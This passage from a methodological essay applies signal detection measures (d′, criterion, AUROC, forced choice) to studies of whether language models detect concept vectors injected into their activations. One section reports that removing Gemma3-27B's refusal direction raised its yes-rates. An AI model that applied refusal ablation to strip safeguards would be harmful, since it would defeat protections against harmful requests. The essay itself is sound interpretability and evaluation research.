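Some later work also combines these two different measures. *Introspection or entropy* tests seven layer positions and five injection strengths per model. It takes the rate at which a model says yes and then names the right concept, and subtracts the rate at which it says yes on control trials. The result is a usable summary of strict success, but the two rates can't be used together to calculate d′ because only the first requires the model to name the right concept.

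### Did refusal ablation improve detection?

Refusal ablation removes the direction in a model's activations that drives it to refuse harmful requests. Macar and colleagues suspected that Gemma3-27B was failing to report real detections because training had taught it to deny having thoughts or internal states. They removed the refusal direction and repeated the injection test at strength 2, because the altered model became less coherent at higher strengths.

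| | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 10.8% | 63.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.0% | 7.3% |
| Difference score | +10.8 points | +56.5 points |
| Joint score | 4.6% | 24.1% |

Macar and colleagues conclude that ablation increases true detection and that the model's default answers understate its introspective capability. The difference score rises more than fivefold. In signal detection terms, this gain could mean that the altered model has better evidence or only that it needs less evidence to say yes.

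After ablation, neither rate is extreme, so d′ is about 1.81 and c is 0.55. Before ablation, d′ depends on how many control trials produced the 0%. These values use the log-linear correction for false alarms:

| Control trials before ablation | d′ before | d′ after | Apparent effect on sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.34 | 1.81 | A clear rise |
| About 430 | 1.81 | 1.81 | None |
| 1,000 | 2.05 | 1.81 | A fall |

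In their summary, Macar and colleagues report testing 500 concepts with 100 trials each, but they give the false-alarm rates without the number of control trials. The 7.3% rate can't come from exactly 100 control trials, because that would produce a whole percentage. When they repeated the ablation on four other models, they used 10 control trials per setting, and 0 false alarms in 10 trials is compatible with a true rate as high as 26%.

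However, even an exact count would not show that sensitivity rose. d′ would have been 1.81 both before and after ablation if the true false-alarm rate before ablation was about 0.12%, or roughly one false alarm in 860 control trials. Sensitivity rose only if the true rate was higher than that, which a record of zero false alarms cannot establish. Under the Gaussian model, a long enough record without false alarms could instead show that sensitivity fell. About 2,600 control trials would put the 95% upper bound on the rate below 0.12%. This calculation treats the other three rates as exact, so a real test would need even more trials.

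A change in the threshold is much easier to support. Both rates rose, as they do when a model accepts weaker evidence. If each version had 100 control trials and the true false-alarm rates were equal, a split at least as uneven as 0 and 7 false alarms would have a probability of only 1.4% (two-sided Fisher exact test). The published rates therefore support a lower threshold if each version had at least about 100 control trials, but they don't show whether the evidence also improved.

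The concept names don't clearly show whether ablation made the model more sensitive or more willing to say yes. Dividing the joint score by the hit rate shows that the model named the right concept on 43% of its hits before ablation and 38% afterwards. Better evidence might have made the names more accurate, but detection could also improve without naming, because Macar and colleagues also found that the two rely on largely different mechanisms in different layers.

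The difference score is the strongest argument for a real gain in sensitivity. If the model either knows or guesses, more guessing can't raise the score from +10.8 points to +56.5. The dispute is therefore again between Model A and Model B, and the same data would settle it. If the unablated model gave graded answers, an experimenter could lower its threshold after the fact until its false alarm rate was also 7.3%, then compare its hit rate with the ablated model's 63.8%.

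Macar and colleagues also trained five models on pairs of answers in which the preferred answer affirmed some functional counterpart to human internal states and the rejected one denied it. The difference score at a strength of 2 rose in all five, and false alarms stayed near zero. Training the models to prefer emotional language also raised hits, but it greatly increased false alarms, so the content of the affirmations mattered and not just a more expressive style. These results don't show whether sensitivity or the threshold changed, since a reluctant model can gain many hits from a lower threshold before false alarms become visible.

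In the other experiment, Macar and colleagues trained a single vector and added it to the model's activations on every trial. It raised detection by 74.7 points on concepts outside the training set. There were no false alarms with or without the vector, so d′ has no upper limit in either condition. They think the vector mainly produces a more assertive reporting style without changing the underlying mechanisms, which is closer to a change in criterion than in sensitivity.

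### When every hit is correct

Extreme hit rates cause the same problem at the other end of the scale. In the first experiment in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, six models either copied the second word of a pair or made one up, and then judged whether the word was external or internal. A hit meant calling a made-up word internal, and a false alarm meant calling a supplied word internal. All six models had a hit rate of 100%, because the words they had made up were still in the conversation.

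With the hit rate fixed at 100%, only the false-alarm rate could vary. There were 1,728 trials with supplied words across six models and two conditions, or 144 for each combination. With 144 trials of each kind, the log-linear correction turns the perfect hit rate into 99.7% and gives the following values:

| Model and condition | Supplied words it called internal | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, questions in separate turns | 52.1% | 2.65 | −1.38 |
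| Llama 3.3 70B, all questions in one turn | 5.6% | 4.27 | −0.57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, questions in separate turns | 0% | 5.40 | 0 |

The Gemma model claimed more than half of the supplied words as its own, yet its d′ is 2.65, far above that of Model A or Model B. Most of that number comes from the corrected hit rate. In this experiment, c always equals d′/2 − 2.70, so the d′ and c columns contain the same information. The experimenters acknowledge that d′ here reflects only false alarms and that neither measure can separate sensitivity from bias.

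Even the false alarms had more than one cause, so a high rate could mean poor copying in one condition and poor source judgment in another. Models sometimes wrote a different word instead of copying the supplied one, and the experimenters found that this error was the strongest predictor of a wrong source judgment. When all the questions came in one turn, Gemma 3 12B miscopied 63.2% of supplied words but judged the source correctly on all 53 trials where it copied the word. When the questions came in separate turns, it miscopied only 10.4% but judged only 53.5% of the correctly copied words to be external.

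If several models in an injection experiment all have 0 false alarms in 100 control trials, ranking them by d′ is the same as ranking them by hit rate, because their d′ values differ only when their hit rates do. A low d′ could then mean either weak evidence or a very strict threshold.

The second reality-monitoring experiment avoided the ceiling by testing the models only after they had gone through a whole list of word pairs. Without feedback, most models had a d′ near 0, but Llama 3.3 70B averaged 2.01 on the shorter lists. With feedback after each answer, its average rose to 2.28, while Gemma 3 12B's fell to −0.95. A clearly negative d′ means that a model can tell the two kinds of word apart but reverses the answers.

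These values can't be compared directly with those from the first experiment, because the experimenters calculated d′ separately for each run, and a run with the shorter list had only five test words of each kind. If they applied the log-linear correction to each run, a perfect run would score 2.77, compared with 5.40 for a perfect record in the first experiment. In that case, Llama's 2.28 is close to the maximum, and a drop from 5.40 to 2.77 between the experiments wouldn't mean that a model had become worse.

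The second experiment also shows why accuracy on one kind of trial can mislead. Without feedback, the models were right on 76.3% of supplied words and only 38.5% of their own. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* describes this as an advantage for external items that feedback nearly eliminated, bringing the accuracies to 56.5% and 56.7%. Treating these averages as one model's hit and correct-rejection rates gives a d′ of 0.42 and a c of 0.51 without feedback, and a d′ of 0.33 and a c of about 0 with it. On average, then, the models stopped favouring the answer "external" after feedback but were no better at telling the words apart. These averages hide large differences between models, including Llama's improvement and Gemma 3 12B's reversal.

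## Scoring graded reports with ROC curves

Because one hit rate and one false-alarm rate can't show how a model's evidence is spread, they don't fix its AUROC, the chance that a random injection trial outscores a random control trial. For Models A and B, it depends on which account of the evidence is right:

| | AUROC if the model knows or guesses | AUROC if evidence is graded |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.81 | 0.90 |
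| Model B | 0.82 | 0.78 |

Experimenters can use graded answers to test the assumptions behind d′, as Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. They can apply many thresholds to the graded answers from the same trials and get a hit rate and a false-alarm rate from each. Plotting the hit rates against the false-alarm rates gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

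### Building the curve from P(yes)

Suppose that an experimenter reads P(yes), the probability that the model's next word is "yes", on five injection trials and five control trials:

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection trials | 40% | 22% | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| Control trials | 12% | 5% | 3% | 2% | 0.4% |

If "no" takes the rest of the probability, a model that always writes the likelier word answers "no" on all ten trials. Its yes-or-no record has no hits and no false alarms. Lower thresholds give a more useful record:

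| Count as yes if P(yes) is at least | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 40% | 0% |
| 9% | 60% | 20% |
| 5% | 80% | 40% |
| 2% | 80% | 80% |
| 1% | 100% | 80% |

To get the AUROC, the experimenter compares every injection trial with every control trial, which makes 25 pairs. The injection trials at 40% and 22% are each higher than all five control trials. The trial at 9% is higher than four, the trial at 5% is higher than three and ties with one, and the trial at 1% is higher than one. Counting the tie as half, the total is 18.5 out of 25, or 0.74. Hanley and McNeil's *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* shows that this fraction equals the area under the ROC curve, which is also the quantity that the Wilcoxon rank test estimates. Ten trials would be far too few for a real experiment.

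P(yes) can fall for reasons unrelated to detection. If an injected "vegetables" vector makes the model likely to start its answer with "vegetables", both "yes" and "no" become less probable. Ranking trials by the difference between the model's raw scores (logits) for the two words, as *Detecting the Disturbance* does, is therefore safer. But a strong injection can also raise "yes" relative to "no" on every question, and AUROC doesn't correct for that.

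The control trials also need to differ from one another. If they all use one prompt, they all have the same P(yes), and the AUROC is the share of injection trials whose P(yes) exceeds that value. A model whose P(yes) rose from 0.2% to 0.3% on every injection would then have a perfect AUROC of 1.0. The experimenter can vary the wording or the preceding text, and should use the same variations on injection trials.

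When a model's token probabilities are unavailable, it can give ratings instead. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that a scale with r ratings gives r − 1 points on the ROC curve. A yes-or-no answer with a confidence rating from 1 to 5 gives ten levels, from a certain no to a certain yes, and therefore nine points. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* uses signed confidence ratings in this way.

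A change in willingness to say yes should not change the AUROC, and Dong and colleagues confirmed this in language models. They steered four models towards acting, then trained each original model to imitate its steered copy. The criterion moved towards acting in all 23 model-benchmark combinations they scored. On the five benchmarks where they could calculate an AUROC from answer probabilities, every change in AUROC was equivalent to zero within a margin of 0.02.

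### Reading the slope in z-coordinates

The ROC curve can also test whether injection trials vary more than control trials. In the model behind d′, let the injection evidence have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ. At a threshold k, z(F) is still −k, but z(H) becomes (μ − k)/σ. Substituting one into the other gives a straight line:

$$z(H) = \frac{\mu}{\sigma} + \frac{1}{\sigma}\, z(F)$$

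The slope is 1/σ, so a slope of 1 means equal spread and a slope below 1 means that the injection evidence is more spread out. Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026), in *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time*, give an example with μ and σ both equal to 1.5:

| Threshold k | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | z(F) | z(H) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 63.1% | −1 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
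| 0 | 50.0% | 84.1% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 84.1% | 95.2% | 1 | 1.67 | 0.67 |

As z(F) rises by 2, z(H) rises by 1.33, so the slope is 0.67, or 1/1.5. The evidence is the same in all three rows, but d′ halves as the threshold falls. *Dissociating sensitivity from bias in the Mini Profile of Music Perception Skills* describes how to check for this in real ratings. If the spreads are equal, d′ should be similar at every cut-off.

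The index d_a corrects for unequal spread. It divides the distance between the means by the root-mean-square of the two standard deviations:

$$d_a = \frac{\mu}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma^2)/2}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\,\bigl(z(H) - s\,z(F)\bigr)$$

Here s is the slope, and when s = 1, d_a reduces to d′. Every row of the example gives a d_a of 1.18. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) writes the last bracket as s·z(H) − z(F), which is correct only if s is the inverse of the slope.

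Unequal spread could also overturn Model A's lead. The counts in this table never change, only the assumed width of the injection curve:

| Width of injection curve relative to control curve | d_a, Model A | d_a, Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.09 |
| 1.5 | 1.31 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 1.22 |

Model B moves ahead once the injection curve is about 1.64 times as wide as the control curve, a slope of 0.61. Miyoshi and colleagues found a similar average width (σ = 1.52) from confidence ratings across 11 datasets of people detecting visual targets. The average d′ was 1.85, compared with a d_a of 1.43, and d′ overstated performance most for people with strict criteria. Many language models are also strict about reporting injections, so their d′ values could be too high for the same reason.

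Cacioli tested three language models and found slopes below 1 in all 42 conditions, with values of 0.63, 0.57 and 0.78 at a standard sampling temperature. However, those curves show how well the probability a model gave to its own answer separates correct trivia answers from incorrect ones. They don't show how much evidence varies across injections.

When a whole curve is available, d_a is a better choice than d′ if the slope differs clearly from 1, especially for comparing models with different thresholds. But d_a still assumes bell curves, and it can be unreliable when most trials fall into a few score ranges. At the lowest temperature Cacioli tested, Mistral had a lower AUROC than Llama (0.620 versus 0.738) but a higher d_a (1.86 versus 1.43), though the 95% interval for Mistral's d_a ran from 1.51 to 4.55. Regrouping the scores into bins with equal numbers of trials changed Mistral's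 d_a substantially but hardly affected its AUROC, so AUROC is the better choice when the two measures disagree like this.

### Detection that doesn't reach the answer

*Latent Introspection*, by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, shows how much a yes-or-no record can miss. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which has 64 layers. They added a concept vector at layers 21 to 42 while the model processed a prewritten opening exchange, then removed the vector and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Because the text was prewritten and the vector was gone, the model couldn't infer the concept from its own words or react to an active vector. It could still use the key-value cache, which stores results of its earlier processing.

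The experimenters also wrote the start of the model's answer, "The answer is", and read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word. They averaged over nine concepts, including cats, death and programming, with ten versions of each vector.

When they simply described concept injection and asked the question, "no" was the likelier answer with or without an injection. Another prompt added a document explaining how a transformer could access its earlier internal states, together with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The results were:

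| | Without the document | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Average P(yes), control trials | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Average P(yes), injection trials | 0.3% | 39.9% |
| Probability shift | 0.1 points | 39.1 points |
| Balanced accuracy | 50.1% | 69.6% |

The 39.9% figure comes from the ICML abstract of *Latent Introspection*, while an earlier version gives 39.2%. *Latent Introspection* uses "sensitivity" to mean P(yes) on injection trials, which is a hit rate, not d′.

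These figures could give very different impressions, depending on how they are reported. The hit rate rises more than a hundredfold, the injection shifts the answer by 39 points, and accuracy rises from chance to about 70%. The 39-point shift and the rise in accuracy are the same result on different scales. If we treat the average probabilities as hit and false-alarm rates, d′ rises from about 0.1 to 2.2. Under the Gaussian model, a lower threshold alone can't explain this rise, because if d′ had stayed at about 0.1, the hit rate would be below 2% at a false-alarm rate of 0.8%.

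An average P(yes) of 39.9% also doesn't show how often "yes" is the likelier answer. P(yes) could be near 40% on every injection, and a model that always writes the likelier word would then never answer yes. Or P(yes) could be near 100% on two fifths of injections and near zero on the rest. A list of the individual probabilities would show how they are distributed and let a reader calculate the AUROC.

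Control questions help to rule out a general push towards "yes". Questions with an obvious answer, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, shifted by less than 0.2 points, but this is weak evidence because their P(yes) was already near 0% or 100%. With the document, an injection multiplied the odds of "yes" by about 82, and the same multiplication would raise a P(yes) of 0.001% to only 0.08%. Ambiguous questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, are a better test. The same change in odds would take them from 50% to 99%, but the earlier version reports shifts of at most 6.1 points. Questions that models often get wrong shifted by up to 25 points, so the effect wasn't completely confined to questions about injection.

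It is less clear that the information about introspection caused the improvement. Falsely telling the Qwen 32B model that the experimenters had fine-tuned its weights worked about as well as the accurate description. Qwen2.5-72B had a balanced accuracy of 55% without a document and 79% to 94% with any of the documents, including meaningless filler text and a passage about balcony gardening. Llama 3.3 70B's balanced accuracy fell from 75.2% to 37.9% with the introspection document, and its false-alarm rate rose to 97%. With that document, its balanced accuracy and false-alarm rate imply a hit rate of about 73%, so it was less likely to say yes when there was an injection than when there wasn't.

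In the 32B model, asking whether some concept "seems particularly salient" gave balanced accuracies of 68% to 84% across documents, compared with 42% to 70% for the question about injected thoughts. However, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge that a model could answer this vaguer question from the direct effect of the concept, without recognising an intervention.

### Is an unspoken probability a self-report?

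Even without the document, the middle layers of the 32B model showed a clear difference between injection and control trials. The experimenters used the logit lens, which applies the network's final conversion from activations to word probabilities at an earlier layer. The difference appeared around layer 48 and peaked around layers 58 to 62, where P(yes) after an injection approached 100%. It then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* reports a similar rise and late suppression in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B.

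One reading is that the model forms a self-report, but something keeps it out of the written answer. The model already separates the two kinds of trial in terms of the words it would use to answer, and changing the prompt can bring the answer out. Training might have taught it to deny unusual abilities, although Pearson-Vogel and colleagues didn't test that explanation. On this reading, a score based only on written answers measures this blocking as much as the model's introspection.

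The other reading is that a report has to be something the model tells someone. Experimenters can extract a great deal of information from activations, including information that never affects what the model says. They also become part of the detector when they choose a layer and a set of words to count as "yes". An injected vector also leaves traces in later processing whether or not the model recognises them as an intervention. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit on their evidence from concept names and don't claim to have shown that the model monitors its own states.

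The case for calling P(yes) a report is much stronger at the final layer. A final P(yes) of 5% means the model will say yes about once in 20 samples, so an AUROC based on it scores the same answering process as a yes-or-no record, but in finer detail. P(yes) at layer 60 has no such link to what the model says. It shows that information about the injection is present, and a paper should report it separately from the model's answers. If the experimenters pick the layer with the largest difference, they also need to test that layer on new trials.

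### Detection at different injection strengths

Experimenters can also vary the evidence itself by changing the injection strength. Dong and colleagues provide a suitable method: they fitted a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the yes rates on their tool questions. With injection strength α in place of their evidence score, the curve is

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\alpha - \tau)}}$$

The threshold τ is the strength at which the model says yes half the time, and a is the slope. Three invented models show how they differ:

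| | a | τ | Yes at strength 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 2 | 3 | 0.2% | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| Model D | 1 | 3 | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| Model E | 2 | 2 | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

The log-odds of a yes are a(α − τ) on an injection trial and −aτ on a control trial. The difference is aα, so the slope a is the sensitivity added by each unit of strength. Models C and E are equally sensitive, but E is more willing to say yes. Models C and D have the same threshold because C is more sensitive but D is more willing to say yes, and these differences cancel out.

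The threshold therefore mixes sensitivity with willingness to say yes. Dong and colleagues found the same thing in their data, where τ was almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.999) with c divided by d′. Their scale also has a natural zero, above which yes is correct and below which no is correct, so a positive τ means the model is cautious. In an injection experiment, yes is the correct answer to every injection, however weak, so the sign of τ doesn't show whether the model is cautious.

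Dong and colleagues fitted 44 open models on 1,880 questions. The slope generally rose with model size within a family and agreed with d′ on three of four other benchmarks. The threshold didn't consistently predict a model's criterion elsewhere, so a threshold from one task is a poor guide to how cautious a model will be in another.

They also treat the threshold τ as impossible to estimate if the slope is nearly flat or the uncertainty is large, and they report only a bound if τ falls outside the tested range. Nine of the 21 models that passed these checks still never reached a yes rate of 50%, so their thresholds came from the fitted curve rather than from observed answers. The same problem would arise for Gemma3-27B at a strength of 4, where it detected fewer than half of the injections.

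Averaging over concepts can also distort the slope. If a model detects "bread" abruptly at a strength of 2 and "secrecy" abruptly at 4, the average rises gradually and makes the model look less sensitive than it is to either concept. Fitting each concept separately avoids this.

The logistic curve only rises, but real detection rates can fall at high injection strengths as answers become incoherent. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, coherence fell with strength in both models, and the detection rates exclude incoherent answers. The fit should cover only strengths at which most answers remain usable. A curve can also rise without better detection. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that in small open models, stronger injections increased a general bias towards "yes" without improving sensitivity. Asking an unrelated control question at every strength would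 reveal that bias.

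## Forced-choice questions when an intervention biases the answer

The formula for d′ assumes that a model applies the same threshold on injection trials and control trials. An injected vector can break this assumption by making "yes" more likely regardless of the question. The hit rate then rises while the false-alarm rate stays the same, and the formula treats the entire increase as sensitivity.

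Suppose that the push lowers the threshold by b standard deviations, but only on injection trials. If the true distance between the two means is μ, then z(H) = μ − k + b and z(F) = −k, so

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) = \mu + b$$

Model A's rates of 40% and 2% gave a d′ of 1.80. A model with no evidence about the injection and a push of 1.80 would produce the same rates. An ROC curve can't separate the two cases. Neither can a record of zero false alarms, because control trials contain no injection and therefore no push. To separate them, the experimenter has to ask a different question.

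### Does an injection push models towards yes?

One test for this bias is to inject the same vector and ask a question whose answer is plainly no. *Detecting the Disturbance* reports this test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with injections at eight layers and five strengths. The experimenters either asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought or asked it a factual question such as "Is the Earth flat?", then recorded the logit for "YES" minus the logit for "NO".

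At layer 0 and a strength of 5, the injection raised this difference by 3.19 logits on the question about injected thoughts and by 3.22 on the factual questions. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by 0.01 logits on average. The yes-or-no answers therefore showed no sign of detection beyond the shift that also appeared on the factual questions.

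The reported detection accuracy of 97.3% for the same setting is easy to misread because the experimenters first subtracted the model's usual 3.96-logit preference for "NO". After the injection, the model still favoured "NO" by 0.77 logits on average. If "YES" and "NO" were its only possible answers, P(yes) would have risen from about 2% to 32%.

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* reports the same correlation, but it isn't an independent replication because three of the same researchers used the same model and the same 40 settings. An appendix also presents the correlation as evidence that the model's yes answers reflect genuine sensitivity, which contradicts the main text's conclusion. The main text is right, because a correlation of 0.999 means the factual answers moved with the answers about injection.

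Lindsey got a different result on his control questions, finding no increase in affirmative responses from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, according to *Introspection Fine-Tuning*. If he counted written answers, this is weak evidence against a bias toward "yes", as with the obvious control questions in *Latent Introspection*. A push of 3.22 logits toward "yes" could raise the yes rate from 1% to 20%, about Opus 4.1's best result, and go unnoticed on questions where the rate starts even closer to zero.

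Macar and colleagues have evidence against one version of the yes-push, in which some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that favours "yes". They divided their 500 concepts into those that Gemma3-27B detected fairly often and those it did not, and found the direction that separates the two groups on average. They then exchanged parts of the vectors between groups:

| | Detected concepts | Undetected concepts |
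|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 66.1% | 8.8% |
| After swapping the part along the direction | 39.0% | 34.2% |
| After swapping everything else | 44.4% | 32.8% |

The two swaps had similar effects. If only that direction mattered, the first would have reversed the detection rates and the second would have done nothing. Another test used pairs of detected concepts and injected the difference between their vectors in both directions, A − B and B − A. The model detected both injections in 23.3% of pairs, although a push along a single line can favour "yes" for only one of them.

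Macar and colleagues grant that a single direction may still contribute. Their results also don't rule out a push toward "yes" that grows with the size of the disturbance, whatever its direction. In their account, injected vectors activate one set of features, which suppresses a second set that promotes a default "no". If the second set also promotes "no" on unrelated questions, suppressing it would be another way of pushing the model toward "yes" in general.

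Injecting a "bread" vector might also make the model say yes because that answer lets it talk about bread. Macar and colleagues tried one prompt that invited the model to discuss any concept it liked after answering no, and another that penalised it for mentioning any concept. Gemma still detected a moderate share of injections under both prompts, with no false alarms, so this explanation is unlikely.

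### Model size or injection depth?

*Introspection Fine-Tuning* suggests that larger models may not have the push toward answering "yes". However, the push was measured in only one model, with 8 billion parameters, so the measurement can't show how the push changes with model size.

The depth of the injection is at least as good an explanation. In Llama, the average shift towards "YES" was 1.65 logits at layer 0 and 0.49 at layer 4. From layer 8 onwards, the average shift was slightly towards "NO". Opus 4.1 and Gemma were tested with much deeper injections, roughly 60% to 67% of the way through the network. At a similar depth in Llama, layer 20 of 32, the shift was 0.41 logits towards "NO", and the adjusted accuracy was within about one point of 50% at every strength. Llama therefore showed no shift towards "YES" and no detection at the depth where the larger models detected injections.

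Raising the injection strength from 1 to 5 at layer 0 also increased Llama's apparent accuracy from 59.5% to 97.3%, entirely through the general push. But the papers scale their vectors differently, so we can't tell from these numbers whether Claude received a weaker injection. Lindsey also kept the vector active throughout the answer, which gives it more opportunity to affect the wording directly than an injection confined to one earlier sentence. An experimenter could separate these explanations by injecting at the same relative depth in several sizes of one model family and asking each model the factual questions.

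### Choosing between alternatives

An experimenter can avoid the problem by removing "yes" from the possible answers. In a two-alternative forced choice, the model sees two sentences and must pick the one that contains the injection. A bias that raises the evidence for both sentences equally does not change which sentence has more evidence.

Suppose that the evidence for each sentence follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the injected sentence's mean is higher by d′. The difference between two independent values has a standard deviation of √2, so the model is correct whenever a bell curve with mean d′ and standard deviation √2 gives a value above zero. If p is the proportion correct, this means

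$$d' = \sqrt{2}\, z(p)$$

A score of 75% gives √2 × 0.674, or about 0.95. A score of 50% gives 0.

With m alternatives, chance is 1/m. The model is correct if the injected sentence beats all m − 1 others, which has the probability

$$p = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \phi(x - d')\,\Phi(x)^{m-1}\,dx$$

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the share of the curve below a point. A computer can solve this for d′. The same sensitivity produces very different percentages:

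| Alternatives | Chance | Correct if d′ = 1 | Correct if d′ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 20% | 49% | 79% |
| 10 | 10% | 34% | 67% |

### Comparing strengths and locating injections

*Detecting the Disturbance* uses both kinds of choice on the same Llama model that failed the yes-or-no test. In the strength comparison, the experimenters injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths, asked the model which injection was stronger, then swapped the strengths and asked again. With injections at layer 3, accuracy was 83% for strengths of 3 and 7, and 73% for strengths of 2 and 6. These scores correspond to d′ values of 1.35 and 0.87, which measure how well the model distinguished a strong injection from a weak one, not an injection from none. For injections at layers 15 to 30, accuracy averaged 47%.

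In the localisation test, the experimenters injected into one of ten sentences and repeated the trial with the injection in each position. They prefilled the model's answer up to the word "SENTENCE", including a claim to detect a thought, and took the number with the highest logit as the model's choice.

| Layer | Strength | Correct (chance 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 88% |
| 3 | 5 | 76% |
| 4 | 8 | 65% |
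| 11 to 20 | All tested | At or below chance |

The 88% is the best of 77 settings, but selection alone could not raise a score from 10% to 88% over 500 predictions. The score gives a d′ of 2.86, equivalent to 98% correct when choosing between two sentences. This is strong evidence that information about the injection's position reaches the model's answer. The evidence comes from early layers, so it doesn't confirm the results that Lindsey, and Macar and colleagues, obtained much deeper in their models.

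*Introspection Fine-Tuning* extends the tests to six models. Llama-1B located the injection among five sentences no better than chance, while the 3B and 8B models reached about 65% and 88% at their best settings. Training the models to name the injected sentence among ten raised Llama-1B's average accuracy across settings from 9.6% to 60.6%, and Llama-8B's from 16.8% to 28.3%.

The claim that this training carried over to comparing strengths has much weaker support. Llama-1B's average on that task rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, but chance is 50%, so the trained model did little better than guessing. The untrained 3B and 8B models were also below chance, at 41.6% and 44.1%. Either these models often chose the weaker injection, or the scoring differed from the description. A preference for one position can't explain scores below chance, because a model that always answers "1" is right exactly half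 the time when each pair is tested in both orders.

### Biases that forced choice leaves in place

Position preference can't raise the average score in a balanced design, but it can hide sensitivity. Suppose that a model favours sentence 1 and is right on 97.5% of trials when sentence 1 has the stronger injection, but on only 48.2% when sentence 2 does. Its average is 72.9%, which gives a d′ of 0.86. Scoring the two positions separately recovers a higher value:

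$$d' = \frac{z(p_1) + z(p_2)}{\sqrt{2}} = \frac{1.96 - 0.05}{1.41} = 1.35$$

*Detecting the Disturbance* corrects the strength comparison in another way, by subtracting the model's preference between "1" and "2" when there is no injection. Readers can't make either correction from a published average without the score for each position.

A more serious problem is that an injection could make one sentence stand out so much that the model names it in answer to almost any question. Forced choice cancels only a bias that affects every option equally, so it would not remove this one. When the experimenters injected into one of five sentences at layer 2, all 32 of layer 3's attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) increased their attention most to that sentence, on every trial. *Detecting the Disturbance* therefore attributes the ability to locate the injection to general-purpose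 mechanisms and not to a specialised introspection circuit. A control would be to ask an unrelated question about the same sentences, such as which would best open a story. If the model picks the injected sentence there too, the localisation score partly reflects this bias.

Forced choice also doesn't measure whether the model would have reported an injection unprompted. In the localisation test, the experimenters wrote the "yes" at the start of the model's answer. A model can score 88% on this test and still deny every injection when asked directly, so a paper that makes a claim about self-report also needs to include the yes-or-no rates.

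### A changed state or a changed prompt

In Lindsey's experiment, "my activations were altered" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. *Can LLMs Introspect?*, by Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, separates the two by adding a condition in which the experimenters leave the activations alone but add text to the prompt, such as "You are obsessed with" followed by a concept.

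With only two answers available, Gemma-3-27B claimed an injection on 10.9% of injection trials, 48.5% of altered-prompt trials and no control trials. It was more than four times as likely to claim an injection when the prompt had been altered as when there was a real injection. Without the altered-prompt trials, it would have looked like a cautious but accurate detector.

Singh and colleagues then told the models about all three conditions and asked which one applied. With one version of the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B gave these answers:

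| Actual condition | Says control | Says injection | Says altered prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Altered prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

The three correct rates average 44.7%, compared with a chance level of 33.3%. This average combines noticing a change with identifying its type, but the two can be scored separately using the table.

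An answer of either "injection" or "altered prompt" counts as noticing a change. The model noticed a change on 77.8% of injection trials and 34.0% of control trials, for a d′ of 1.18. The score for identifying the kind of change uses only the trials on which the model reported one. On those, it answered "injection" for 51.7% of injections and 38.4% of altered prompts, for a d′ of 0.34. So the model was fairly good at noticing an injection, but much worse at telling it apart from an altered prompt. Rates varied widely between concepts, so even the 0.34 is uncertain. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B claimed an injection slightly more often on altered-prompt trials (30.9%) than on injection trials (28.9%).

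The results in the 70B table only partly fit the generic anomaly detection that Singh and colleagues suspect. The model reported a change on 45.0% of altered-prompt trials, far fewer than on injection trials. A general anomaly detector might be expected to flag both, although the experimenters had chosen the injection settings that gave the best accuracy and had no equivalent way to match the strength of the added text. The model could have found the altered prompts simply by reading them, so missing most of them also suggests that it had trouble with the three-way question.

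In another experiment, Lindsey injected a concept over the tokens of a sentence and found that models could report the injected "thought" and still transcribe the sentence. He reports that all the models performed substantially above chance and that Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best. This shows that the injected concept and the text remained separable, but not that a model could tell which kind of change had occurred, because the task already supplied that distinction.

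Singh and colleagues want evidence of a separate second-order process, which even a perfect three-way score would not provide. They describe a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. This rule could be highly accurate without representing anything about its own processing, so part of the evidence has to come from inside the model.

The reply is that noticing any anomaly is still a limited form of access. Lindsey allows that a model may recognise only one property of an injected thought, such as its being unusual in context. An injection also leaves no trace in the prompt, so a model that notices one must be using information from its activations. Singh and colleagues accept that the injection test meets this condition by design, and their criticism concerns the stronger notion of introspection. Both positions are therefore compatible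 with the same scores, provided that a paper that compares injection trials only with ordinary control trials claims that the model detected an anomaly, not that it recognised an injection.

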